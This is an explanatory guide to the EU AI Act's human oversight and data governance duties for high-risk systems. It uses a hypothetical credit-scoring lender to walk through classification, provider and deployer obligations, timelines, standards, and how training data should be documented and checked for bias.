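# Human oversight and data governance for high-risk AI systems: what the rules require and how to meet them

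## What human oversight and data governance mean in AI law

Human oversight and data governance are legal duties that apply to AI systems whose errors can seriously harm people, such as software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or reads medical scans. Human oversight is supervision by people who can understand a system, disregard or override its output, or stop it, to reduce the risk that remains after its makers have done their work. Data governance consists of the documented choices and checks an organisation uses to select, prepare, test and correct the system's data.

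Both duties come mainly from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a regulation that directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. Under Article 1, the Act aims to improve the single market for AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 10 sets out the data duty and Article 14 the oversight duty. Both articles cover only high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring, so a loan application can illustrate both.

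### From old loans to a new decision

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The important word is "infers", which in practice usually means that nobody wrote out the rules the system uses to reach its result. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, lists inference among the definition's seven elements.

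A hypothetical lender buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The lender receives 60,000 applications a year. The system estimates each applicant's chance of failing to repay and recommends refusal in 12,000 cases. A reviewer on the lender's staff looks at every recommended refusal before it goes out.

The software company began with a file of old loans. Each row held what a bank knew about a borrower on the day of the application and, beside it, what happened afterwards: the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training is a search for numbers, called parameters, that bring a formula's predictions as close as possible to those known outcomes. In a toy version with only two facts per borrower, the result might look like this:

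z = −3 + 2d + 0.8m

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the share of income that goes on existing debts and m is the number of missed payments in the past two years. The values −3, 2 and 0.8 came from the training procedure, not from anyone at the company. The procedure started from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the error on the old loans. Commercial systems use many more facts and often formulas that no one can read at a glance, but they get their parameters in much the same way.

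Now suppose a woman applies for a loan. She spends 45% of her income on debts and, according to a credit bureau, has missed two payments. That gives z = −0.5 and a chance of default of about 38%. The cut-off is 25%, so the system recommends refusal. If the missed payments actually belong to someone else with the same name, the correct value is m = 0, the chance drops to about 11%, and the system recommends approval. The first recommendation was wrong because a false fact went into the formula. Errors can also enter earlier. If the old file contained hardly any self-employed borrowers, the formula may be inaccurate for a self-employed applicant even when every fact in the application is true.

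The Act classifies data by how it is used in this process. Training data are the old loans used to fit the system's parameters. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that training does not determine, such as how many facts the formula may use. This tuning is partly meant to prevent overfitting, where a formula fits chance patterns in the old loans and then fails on new people. Validation data may be taken from the training set. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market. Input data, such as the 45% and the two missed payments in this example, are the data the finished system receives or collects itself and uses to produce an output.

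Article 10 covers training, validation and testing data. It requires data management practices that suit the system's intended purpose, from recording where the data came from to checking for bias. Input data, which the lender handles after buying the system, fall under a different part of the Act. The woman whose file lists a stranger's missed payments could therefore be assessed by a system whose maker had fully complied with Article 10.

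### Who has duties, and for which systems

The software company in this example is the provider, which means it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A lender that built a scoring system for its own use would be both. Documents from before 2024 often call the deployer the "user", which can mislead because the term meant the lender and not the loan applicant, whom the duties protect.

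A system counts as high-risk because of what it is for. The Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The same method that estimates loan defaults could estimate which subscribers will cancel a magazine without triggering the human oversight or data governance duties. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes hiring and credit, or because it is part of a product already subject to EU safety law under Annex I, such as a medical device. The Act bans some practices outright, and high-risk systems face the strictest rules among those that may still be sold and used.

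### Taking part in a decision, monitoring a system, auditing it

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It lists five things the person assigned to oversee the system must be able to do, including overriding an output. Papers differ on what effective oversight means. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, separates them slightly, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement rather than a formality and effective oversight as having a tangible good effect on outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues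 propose judging effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under any of these definitions, a signed form is weak evidence of effective oversight.

People can also have quite different causal roles in a running system, which everyday phrases like "a human in the loop" don't distinguish. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test for the role by asking whether a decision would still result if the person did nothing. If not, the person is a gate, a necessary part of every decision. If so, but the person could block or change the decision, the person is a switch.

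At the example lender, the reviewer who must sign each of the 12,000 refusals is a gate. The other 48,000 applications pass without a signature, and the risk manager who watches the approval figures and can suspend the system is a switch. Small changes in procedure can move a person from one role to the other. If refusals went out automatically after 24 hours unless the reviewer objected, the reviewer would become a switch. A backlog, which now only delays answers to applicants, would then result in refusals that no one had read.

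The timing of human review also matters. A manager who reads a lender's logs once a week can correct later decisions, but can help applicants refused that week only if the lender holds its decision letters until the review.

Baum and Laux conclude from this that Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for a switch: someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and who is actually able to intervene. In their view, a decision never requires action from an overseer in that role. By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". People commonly read it as requiring a gate, meaning a person who must approve each decision, and a clerk who approves everything unread arguably meets that requirement as worded.

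The Act is less clear-cut than that last claim suggests. Article 14 expressly covers systems that supply recommendations for decisions that people take, and the person who decides will often be the only candidate for overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but warn that this reduces critical distance somewhat. To remedy this, they propose adding independent people at a different level. Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement as layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight that enforces legal and contractual obligations. The lender's reviewer provides real-time oversight, while an analyst who notices that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since March provides systemic oversight.

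In *SCHUFA*, a case named after a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The lender therefore also should not assume that a score is only preparation for a human decision.

Auditors examine, usually afterwards and from outside, whether the provider and deployer did what the law required. They don't take part in decisions or stand ready to interrupt the system. Under the Act, this work falls partly to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, and for some systems to notified bodies, independent organisations that assess a system against the requirements. An auditor may discover, after the woman has received her letter, that her refusal was one of hundreds of the same kind.

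Overseers who are present and have authority may still rely too much on a system's output, a tendency called automation bias. Article 14 requires that they be able to remain aware of it. A reviewer who opens a file headed "38%, refuse" may read everything below it as confirmation. Experiments have found the bias even in experienced professionals such as radiologists. The EDPS argues that a process amounts to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and a deployer whose staff lean heavily on recommendations should treat the system as if it operated alone.

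### How the two duties are supposed to work together

The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, give the reasons for these requirements. Recital 66 lists data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and several others as necessary to mitigate risk. According to *Recital 67*, good data reduce risk at the source by helping a system perform safely and as intended and avoid unlawful discrimination. Under Article 14, human oversight then addresses in particular the risks that persist after providers have met the other requirements. *Recital 73* adds that overseers need the competence, training and authority for the job.

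A little arithmetic makes the idea concrete. Call N the number of recommended refusals, e the share of them that are wrong, and c the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of people whom the lender wrongly refuses is then:

wrong refusals = N × e × (1 − c)

If a tenth of the lender's 12,000 recommended refusals are mistaken and reviewers catch half of those, 600 people are still wrongly refused. If better training data cut the error rate to 6% and reviewers still caught half the mistakes, that number would fall to 360. Neither measure has to be perfect, because better data reduces the number of mistakes and reviewers catch some of those that remain.

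Records are the third element. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it argued in its *Explanatory Memorandum* that testing, risk management and human oversight would minimise erroneous or biased decisions, and that where violations of rights still happened, traceability and strong checks by authorities afterwards would make redress possible. In the woman's case, a log of the input would show the two missed payments and where they came from. Documentation of the training data would show how many self-employed borrowers the old file contained, and the review record would show who signed the refusal and when. Together, these records could help show whether the fault lay with the credit bureau, the software company, or the lender and its reviewer.

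The theory's formula treats e and c as independent, but they may not be. Reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. If better data cut e to 6% but c fell from a half to a fifth, 576 people would still be wrongly refused, and nearly all the benefit of the better data would be lost. The EDPS also warns that organisations that count on human checks may put less effort into testing, which would raise e. It holds that oversight should complement sound systems and cannot compensate for defective ones.

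Some errors also get past both defences for the same reason. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the lender's own file, for example, finds the same two missed payments there. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, which the formula does not include. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias, and that a bad arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Most of the theory depends on how large c is in practice and whether it stays that large in a busy office.

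### Where the rules came from

The pairing of human oversight with data governance is older than the AI Act. In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. The group's voluntary *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019, listed seven requirements. These included "human agency and oversight", "privacy and data governance" and "accountability", which gave a key role to audits of algorithms, data and design. The guidelines also named three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Scholars still disagree about which of these Article 14 of the Act requires, partly because it uses none of the labels.

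More than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on the guidelines. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that moved towards binding rules, and the consultation on it drew 1,215 contributions. More than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, preferred that companies assess their own high-risk systems before release and that authorities check afterwards.

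The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* on 21 April 2021. According to its memorandum, the requirements for high-risk systems derive from the 2019 guidelines. To turn ethical principles into law, the Commission used the model of EU product safety law, under which a maker must show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. This is why Article 14, which concerns human supervision, opens with an instruction to the people who design the system. For most of the uses in Annex III, the proposal let providers show compliance through their own internal checks, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Where no outsider inspects a system before release, any later review depends heavily on the records.

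The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Under a July 2026 amendment, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I.

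## Finding out which duties apply, to whom and from when

Articles 10 and 14 apply to the lender's scoring system only if it is high-risk, so classification comes before any work on data or supervision. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, so earlier guides give dates and some definitions that no longer hold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version, includes the new wording.

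The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the European Commission interprets Article 6, which covers classification. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow them. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Anyone classifying a system should check whether the final version has replaced the draft.

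### Is the use or the product on the list?

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer does little to narrow that purpose. If the terms of service exclude credit decisions but the sales examples show them, the European Commission would still treat credit decisions as part of the purpose. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this approach a very significant expansion, because general-purpose chatbots could fall under it.

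Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its use is one of those listed within these areas. Point 5(b), for example, covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score.

The draft draws some fine lines around that point:

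- The score can be a number, a ranking or a label.
- A tool whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud falls outside, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment.
- A tool that only sets prices falls outside, but one that scores and prices in a single process falls inside.
- Loans for leisure or travel do not count as essential services. A provider that sells its system solely for such loans can keep it out of the high-risk class, but has to be able to demonstrate that limit to the authority.

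Self-employed people are natural persons under the draft, but a system that scores a sole trader's business using only business data falls outside point 5(b). Two sole traders who are refused similar loans could therefore have different protection, depending on which data the system used.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an independent body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only serves convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it still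 qualifies because its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly and manufacturers follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead (Cooley, 2026).

### Why adding a person does not change the class

In its draft, the European Commission rejects the argument that a company can avoid the high-risk duties by putting a person between the system and the decision and saying that the system only advises. Adding a person at the end of the process does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is a requirement for systems that are already high-risk, so it cannot also exempt them.

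Human involvement does bear on Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
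- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

How people work with the system can help show that its task is this limited. In one of the Commission's examples, a program summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It qualifies for the exemption because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A program that ranked documents or marked them as "useful" or "less useful" would not count as performing a narrow procedural task. A program that recommended an outcome in the individual case would not count as preparatory, however carefully the official read the file. For pattern detection, "proper"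 review means that a person considers the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment.

Once a provider validly claims the exemption, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or the deployer, including the deployer's duty to assign competent people with authority. The exemption for the summarising program therefore depends on a human check that the Act no longer obliges anyone to staff or train for. A market surveillance authority can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules, but it must first notice the problem. To help it do so, the provider must document before release what the system is for, why Annex III covers it, which exemption condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement,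 but according to Cooley the Parliament and the Council kept it, with a simplified procedure.

The lender's supplier cannot rely on Article 6(3), which never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. A credit score based on an applicant's debts and missed payments fits that definition. The system would still be high-risk even if the lender had a reviewer read all 60,000 applications rather than only the 12,000 recommended refusals. Splitting it into small modules would not help either, because the Commission assesses modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person.

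### Which duties fall on the lender and which on its supplier

The example lender, which makes ordinary consumer loans to individuals in the EU, is the deployer, and the software company is the provider. The amended Act divides their duties roughly as follows.

| Matter | Software company (provider) | Lender (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Governs the training, validation and testing data (Article 10) | Ensures that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26) |
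| Human oversight | Builds oversight measures into the system, or specifies measures for the lender to carry out (Article 14) | Assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Before use | Assesses conformity, signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and registers the system | Assesses the impact on fundamental rights and notifies the authority of the results (Article 27) |
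| During use | Monitors the system after sale; corrects, withdraws or disables it if it does not comply | Monitors operation, reports serious incidents and suspends use if the system presents a risk |
| Logs | Keeps those under its control for at least six months | Keeps those under its control for at least six months |
| Applicants | No direct contact | Tells them it uses the system and, on request, explains its part in a decision that harms them |

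The lender has more duties than its role as a customer suggests. Most private companies that use Annex III systems do not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but Article 27 requires it of those that use them for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Banks and other regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

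A breach of the provider's duties or of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is whichever is lower. Article 27 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for skipping the impact assessment is left to national law.

Roles depend on who runs the system. If a credit agency runs it and sells the lender only the resulting scores, the European Commission also treats that arrangement as high-risk, with the agency as deployer. On that reading, the agency would have to assign overseers for the scoring system, while the lender would write the refusal letters.

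A deployer can also become a provider without writing any software. Under Article 25 this happens in three circumstances, and the lender could unintentionally end up in any of them.

The lender puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk system. The two companies may allocate the obligations differently by contract.

The lender makes a **substantial modification** if it changes the system in a way the supplier did not plan for in its conformity assessment, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the formula on the lender's own old loans could well qualify. Moving the 25% cut-off within a range the supplier had tested and documented probably would not.

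The lender also becomes a provider if it uses a system that is not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. For example, the draft places marketing tools that sort customers into groups for personalised offers outside point 5(b), as long as the groups play no part in assessing creditworthiness. If the lender starts refusing loans to one of the groups, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that companies can easily make the same mistake with general-purpose AI tools.

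The original provider is then no longer considered the provider of that specific system, and the lender takes on the duties in Article 16, including responsibility for training data it has never seen. The original provider must normally help, which the Omnibus defined as supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also added fines for refusing. But the duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a marketing tool's terms say this, the lender could have to meet all of the obligations without the documents it needs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the boundary of "substantial modification" may become clearer.

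### From when, and why the dates moved

The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

Its supporters argued that companies could not prepare without standards and guidance. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission published its own classification guidelines more than three months after the legal deadline of 2 February 2026. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*,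 2026). Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, told a parliamentary committee in January that the extra time would allow work on guidelines and standards to provide legal certainty.

That case is weaker because the standards are voluntary. The requirements have been public since 2024, and a provider may show in other ways that it meets them. Without standards, compliance is less certain and probably more expensive for a credit-scoring company, but still possible. In biometrics, however, a provider of, say, a face recognition system may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, it has to go through a notified body.

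A more serious objection concerns systems already on the market. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on sale before the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Because the Omnibus moved that date, Annex III systems first sold during the extra 16 months also qualify for the exemption. Cooley reads it as covering a type and model, not just individual copies. On that reading, if the software company first sold its scoring system in June 2027, the lender could buy the same version in 2029 and neither would have any high-risk duties under the Act. The applicant with a stranger's missed payments on her file would have to rely on data protection and consumer law. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old system, since a redesign that served self-employed borrowers better might trigger all the high-risk duties.

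Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems don't change. Some summaries, including Cooley's, present this date as a new extension, but it was already in the 2024 Act.

In the example, the software company releases a substantially redesigned system in early 2028 and the lender buys that version, so the full set of duties applies to both of them.

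### Where the standards stand

By late October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard written to support the high-risk rules, EN 18286 on quality management. European Parliament Research dates its publication to that month and lists the rest as still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported that in the summer the draft on logging (prEN 18229-1) was open for public consultation until 20 August, while the drafts on bias (prEN 18283) and on the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284) were with the Commission and due for consultation in September. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the draft on human oversight (prEN 18229-3) only as under development. The 2027 deadline therefore leaves little time for standards on oversight and data, the two subjects that matter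 most to the lender.

A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no special legal effect until the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means an authority has to prove non-compliance instead of the provider having to prove compliance.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286 has procedures for managing quality, but its past loan data may still include hardly any self-employed borrowers. The presumption also does not cover the lender's duties, because for high-risk systems Article 40 ties it to the requirements on the system itself, not to the duties of its user. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence. Many companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for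 AI management systems, but these do not confer the presumption because, according to the Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

### What other jurisdictions ask

Other governments regulate some of the same decisions with lighter or narrower rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, but a bill that would have covered private companies lapsed in January 2025.

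Colorado's law is the least settled of the four. The legislature passed an AI act in 2024, then postponed its start date from February to June 2026 while arguments over its content continued. The table describes the act as passed, so a company doing business there should check what has amended or replaced it.

| Jurisdiction | Who has the duties | Human oversight | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Businesses that supply or use "high-impact" AI, including for loan screening | People must manage and supervise the system | Explain, as far as technically feasible, the main criteria behind results and give an overview of the training data |
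| US federal agencies | Agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Human oversight and intervention, with trained operators | Assess whether the data is of adequate quality and suits the purpose |
| Colorado (2024 act as passed) | Developers and deployers of AI for consequential decisions, including lending | An appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible | Developers document training data and its governance; consumers can correct wrong personal data |
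| Canada | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | Test for unintended bias before launch; check that data is relevant, accurate and up to date |

The lender would fall within the South Korean and Colorado rules but outside the American federal and Canadian ones, which cover only the government's own use of AI. Canada's approach is the closest to what Baum and Laux call a gate, a person without whom no decision results. Colorado's 2024 act would involve a person only after a refusal, and only if the applicant appeals. A woman refused because her file contained someone else's missed payments would also have a right to correct the record.

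## Choosing, collecting and documenting the training data

Before the software company sells its scoring system to the lender, it has to be able to account for the old loans on which the formula is based. Article 10(2) of the AI Act lists what a provider's data governance must cover. Points (a) to (e) and (h) concern how the provider chooses, collects, prepares and describes its data, and points (f) and (g) concern bias. The July 2026 amendment leaves this list unchanged, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. A provider that builds an AI system without training a model has to apply the list only to the testing data.

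The Act prescribes no format for the list. For the file of old loans, a useful record could look like this:

| Point of Article 10(2) | What the record should contain | Signs of a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | What the formula predicts and over what period, which facts it uses, which alternatives the company rejected and why | Only the final choices appear, or every explanation dates from after the release |
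| (b) Origin | Which banks supplied the loans, when they made them, under what contract, and why they first collected the data | A data vendor's name with nothing behind it |
| (c) Preparation | Each step from the banks' files to the final table, with row counts before and after, and who set the labels by what rule | Nobody can rebuild the table from the source files |
| (d) Assumptions | What each column stands for, what it misses, and the evidence linking the two | Circular definitions, such as "income: the applicant's income" |
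| (e) Quantity and suitability | How many loans and defaults the file holds for each group and period | One total for the whole file |
| (h) Gaps | Who or what is missing, which uses that affects, and what the company did about it | "None identified" |

### Design choices and origin

The software company's most important design choice is what to count as a default. It could count borrowers who fall 90 days behind within one year or within three, and the same loans would produce a different formula in each case. If the company tries both and keeps the one-year version because it scores better in tests, the record should include both results. An authority that sees only the chosen version can't tell whether anyone considered borrowers who fall behind in the second year.

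For personal data, point (b) also requires the company to record the original purpose of collection. The banks collected their customers' details to decide on and manage loans, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. The GDPR ties personal data to specified purposes, so the company needs a legal ground for the reuse as well as this record.

Teams may be tempted to use data of unclear origin when it improves results. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed fourteen people in the EU between April and December 2025, ten in technical roles such as data science and four in compliance roles at audit firms. One question described a promising outside dataset of uncertain origin. Several interviewees would have blocked it until someone had clarified how it was collected and on what legal basis. Others admitted that deadlines sometimes take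 priority, and one said they might run experiments with it to see whether it helped. The company should record such an experiment even if it later drops the data, because the results may have influenced the design. Providers that build on general-purpose models have less control over data origin, because they often cannot find out what data the model's maker used.

### From raw files to labelled examples

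A non-binding guide to Article 10 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes this work as a life cycle. The provider decides what information the system needs, collects it, prepares it, makes it available to the developers and finally deletes it or transfers it to someone else. Preparation is by far the longest stage. It can include converting data to a common format, sampling, combining or adding columns, and labelling (attaching to each example the answer the system should learn). AESIA considers quality checks and bias analysis necessary in every project, and the other steps necessary only where the data needs them. The guide dates from December 2025, so it still cites the deleted Article 10(5) and the old deadline of August 2026.

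One of its running examples is a system that helps a manufacturer decide which employees to promote. The company first requires every employee record to have a joining date and a status, and any leaving date to come after the joining date. Software checks these rules daily, and the director of human resources reviews a weekly report. When the company takes over a Japanese firm, it converts salaries from yen to euros. It also turns daily production records into an average number of parts per worker. Office staff make no parts, so the company splits the data and trains one system for the factory and another for the office.

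The data then has to be labelled. In AESIA's example, data scientists agree on criteria with human resources, then mark whether each past employee should be promoted. This step is riskier than it looks in the guide. The daily checks would catch a leaving date in the wrong decade but not a mistaken view of who deserves promotion, and the system would learn that view as fact. The company could have two people separately label the same few hundred employees and record how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of cases, the record should show that the "correct" labels are uncertain.

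In the same example, a former employee asks the company to erase their data. Human resources traces every copy, the IT team removes them, and someone writes a report. The company judges that losing one person's data will not affect the system. Wang and Groth's interviewees described deletion as harder in practice, because traces of a deleted person survive in derived columns, old extracts and past training sets. One engineer said that retraining a model to remove them becomes "expensive or infeasible". Deletion is much easier if the record of preparation under point (c) lists every table made from the original.

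### What the data are assumed to measure

Point (d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". AESIA links this point to the first stage of its life cycle, deciding what information the system needs, and gives the example of an insulin pump that needs readings of blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. Listing the information needed is only part of the job, because often nobody can record the thing a system should predict, and developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The assumption that the proxy is good enough may then be the most important thing in the file.

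The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores alongside the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

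The cause was the label. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict what patients would cost, although the programme was for people with complex health needs. Sicker people usually cost more because they tend to need more treatment. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They pointed to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to how doctors and Black patients interact.

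Testing the algorithm against its own label, cost, would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Patients with the same score had roughly the same later costs whatever their race ($5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score). Only measurements from outside the label, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, showed how badly the algorithm ranked patients by need.

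Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training new models in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase is better read as a measure of the original disparity than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

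Human review did little to help. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients predicted to be sickest at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

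The developers did not choose cost carelessly, since the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers already held cost data, and others in the industry made the same choice. But if they had written down the assumption that cost reflects need equally well for all patients, a reviewer could have checked it. The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it then worked with the researchers on a label combining predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

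Such a check need not require a large sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least distorted of three possible labels in health care data from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The provider must, however, have collected more than one candidate label.

A bank can influence the label in the loan file, even though it only records whether a borrower repaid. If the bank gave payment holidays mainly to salaried customers, a salaried borrower who lost a job may appear as "repaid" and a self-employed borrower with the same difficulty as "defaulted". The formula would then partly reflect whom the bank chose to help. A good entry under point (d) would state how each bank treated late payers and whether its policy changed over time.

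### Applicants who never got a loan

The loan file also leaves out refused applicants, although the finished system will score everyone who applies. Files of old loans normally have this gap because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. A search for empty cells would not reveal the gap.

Suppose 1,000 people with two missed payments applied to a bank for loans. It refused 900 and lent to the 100 whose branch manager knew them to be reliable. Ten of those 100 defaulted, and 270 of the other 900 would have defaulted if the bank had lent to them. The default rate is 10% in the file but would be 28% among all the applicants, so a formula trained on the file would treat two missed payments as far less serious than they are. A formula can also overstate risk. If the bank refused self-employed people out of habit, the file contains little evidence that they would have repaid.

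The lender then repeats the problem. It eventually learns which approved applicants default, but if it turns away the woman whose file contains a stranger's missed payments, it never learns that she would have repaid. It therefore cannot work out from its own repayment records what share of its refusals were mistaken, and retraining the system on those records would carry over the same gap.

Credit modellers have several partial remedies:

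- They can estimate what refused applicants would have done and add those estimates to the training data, which they call reject inference. If the estimates come only from approved borrowers, they add assumptions and no new facts.
- They can ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This covers only people who found credit elsewhere, perhaps on different terms, and needs a legal ground under the GDPR.
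- They can approve a small random share of applicants whom the system would refuse, and wait.

Only the random approvals show directly whether people recommended for refusal would repay. If the lender approved 2% of its 12,000 recommended refusals, it would make 240 extra loans a year. If the true default rate were 35%, about 84 borrowers would default, costing the lender about €250,000 at an assumed loss of €3,000 each, minus the interest on the other loans. The lender could estimate the default rate to within about six percentage points, but if only 24 of the borrowers were self-employed, it would learn very little about that group's rate. Some borrowers would also be left with debts they cannot repay, so the lender should limit the trial to people just beyond the cut-off, and consumer credit law may require this limit.

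Whichever remedy it uses, the provider should record how many refused applicants are missing, what rules the banks used to refuse them, and how much the correction changes the formula. If the file contains only borrowers, the provider should not describe it as a sample of "applicants".

### Enough data, and the gaps that remain

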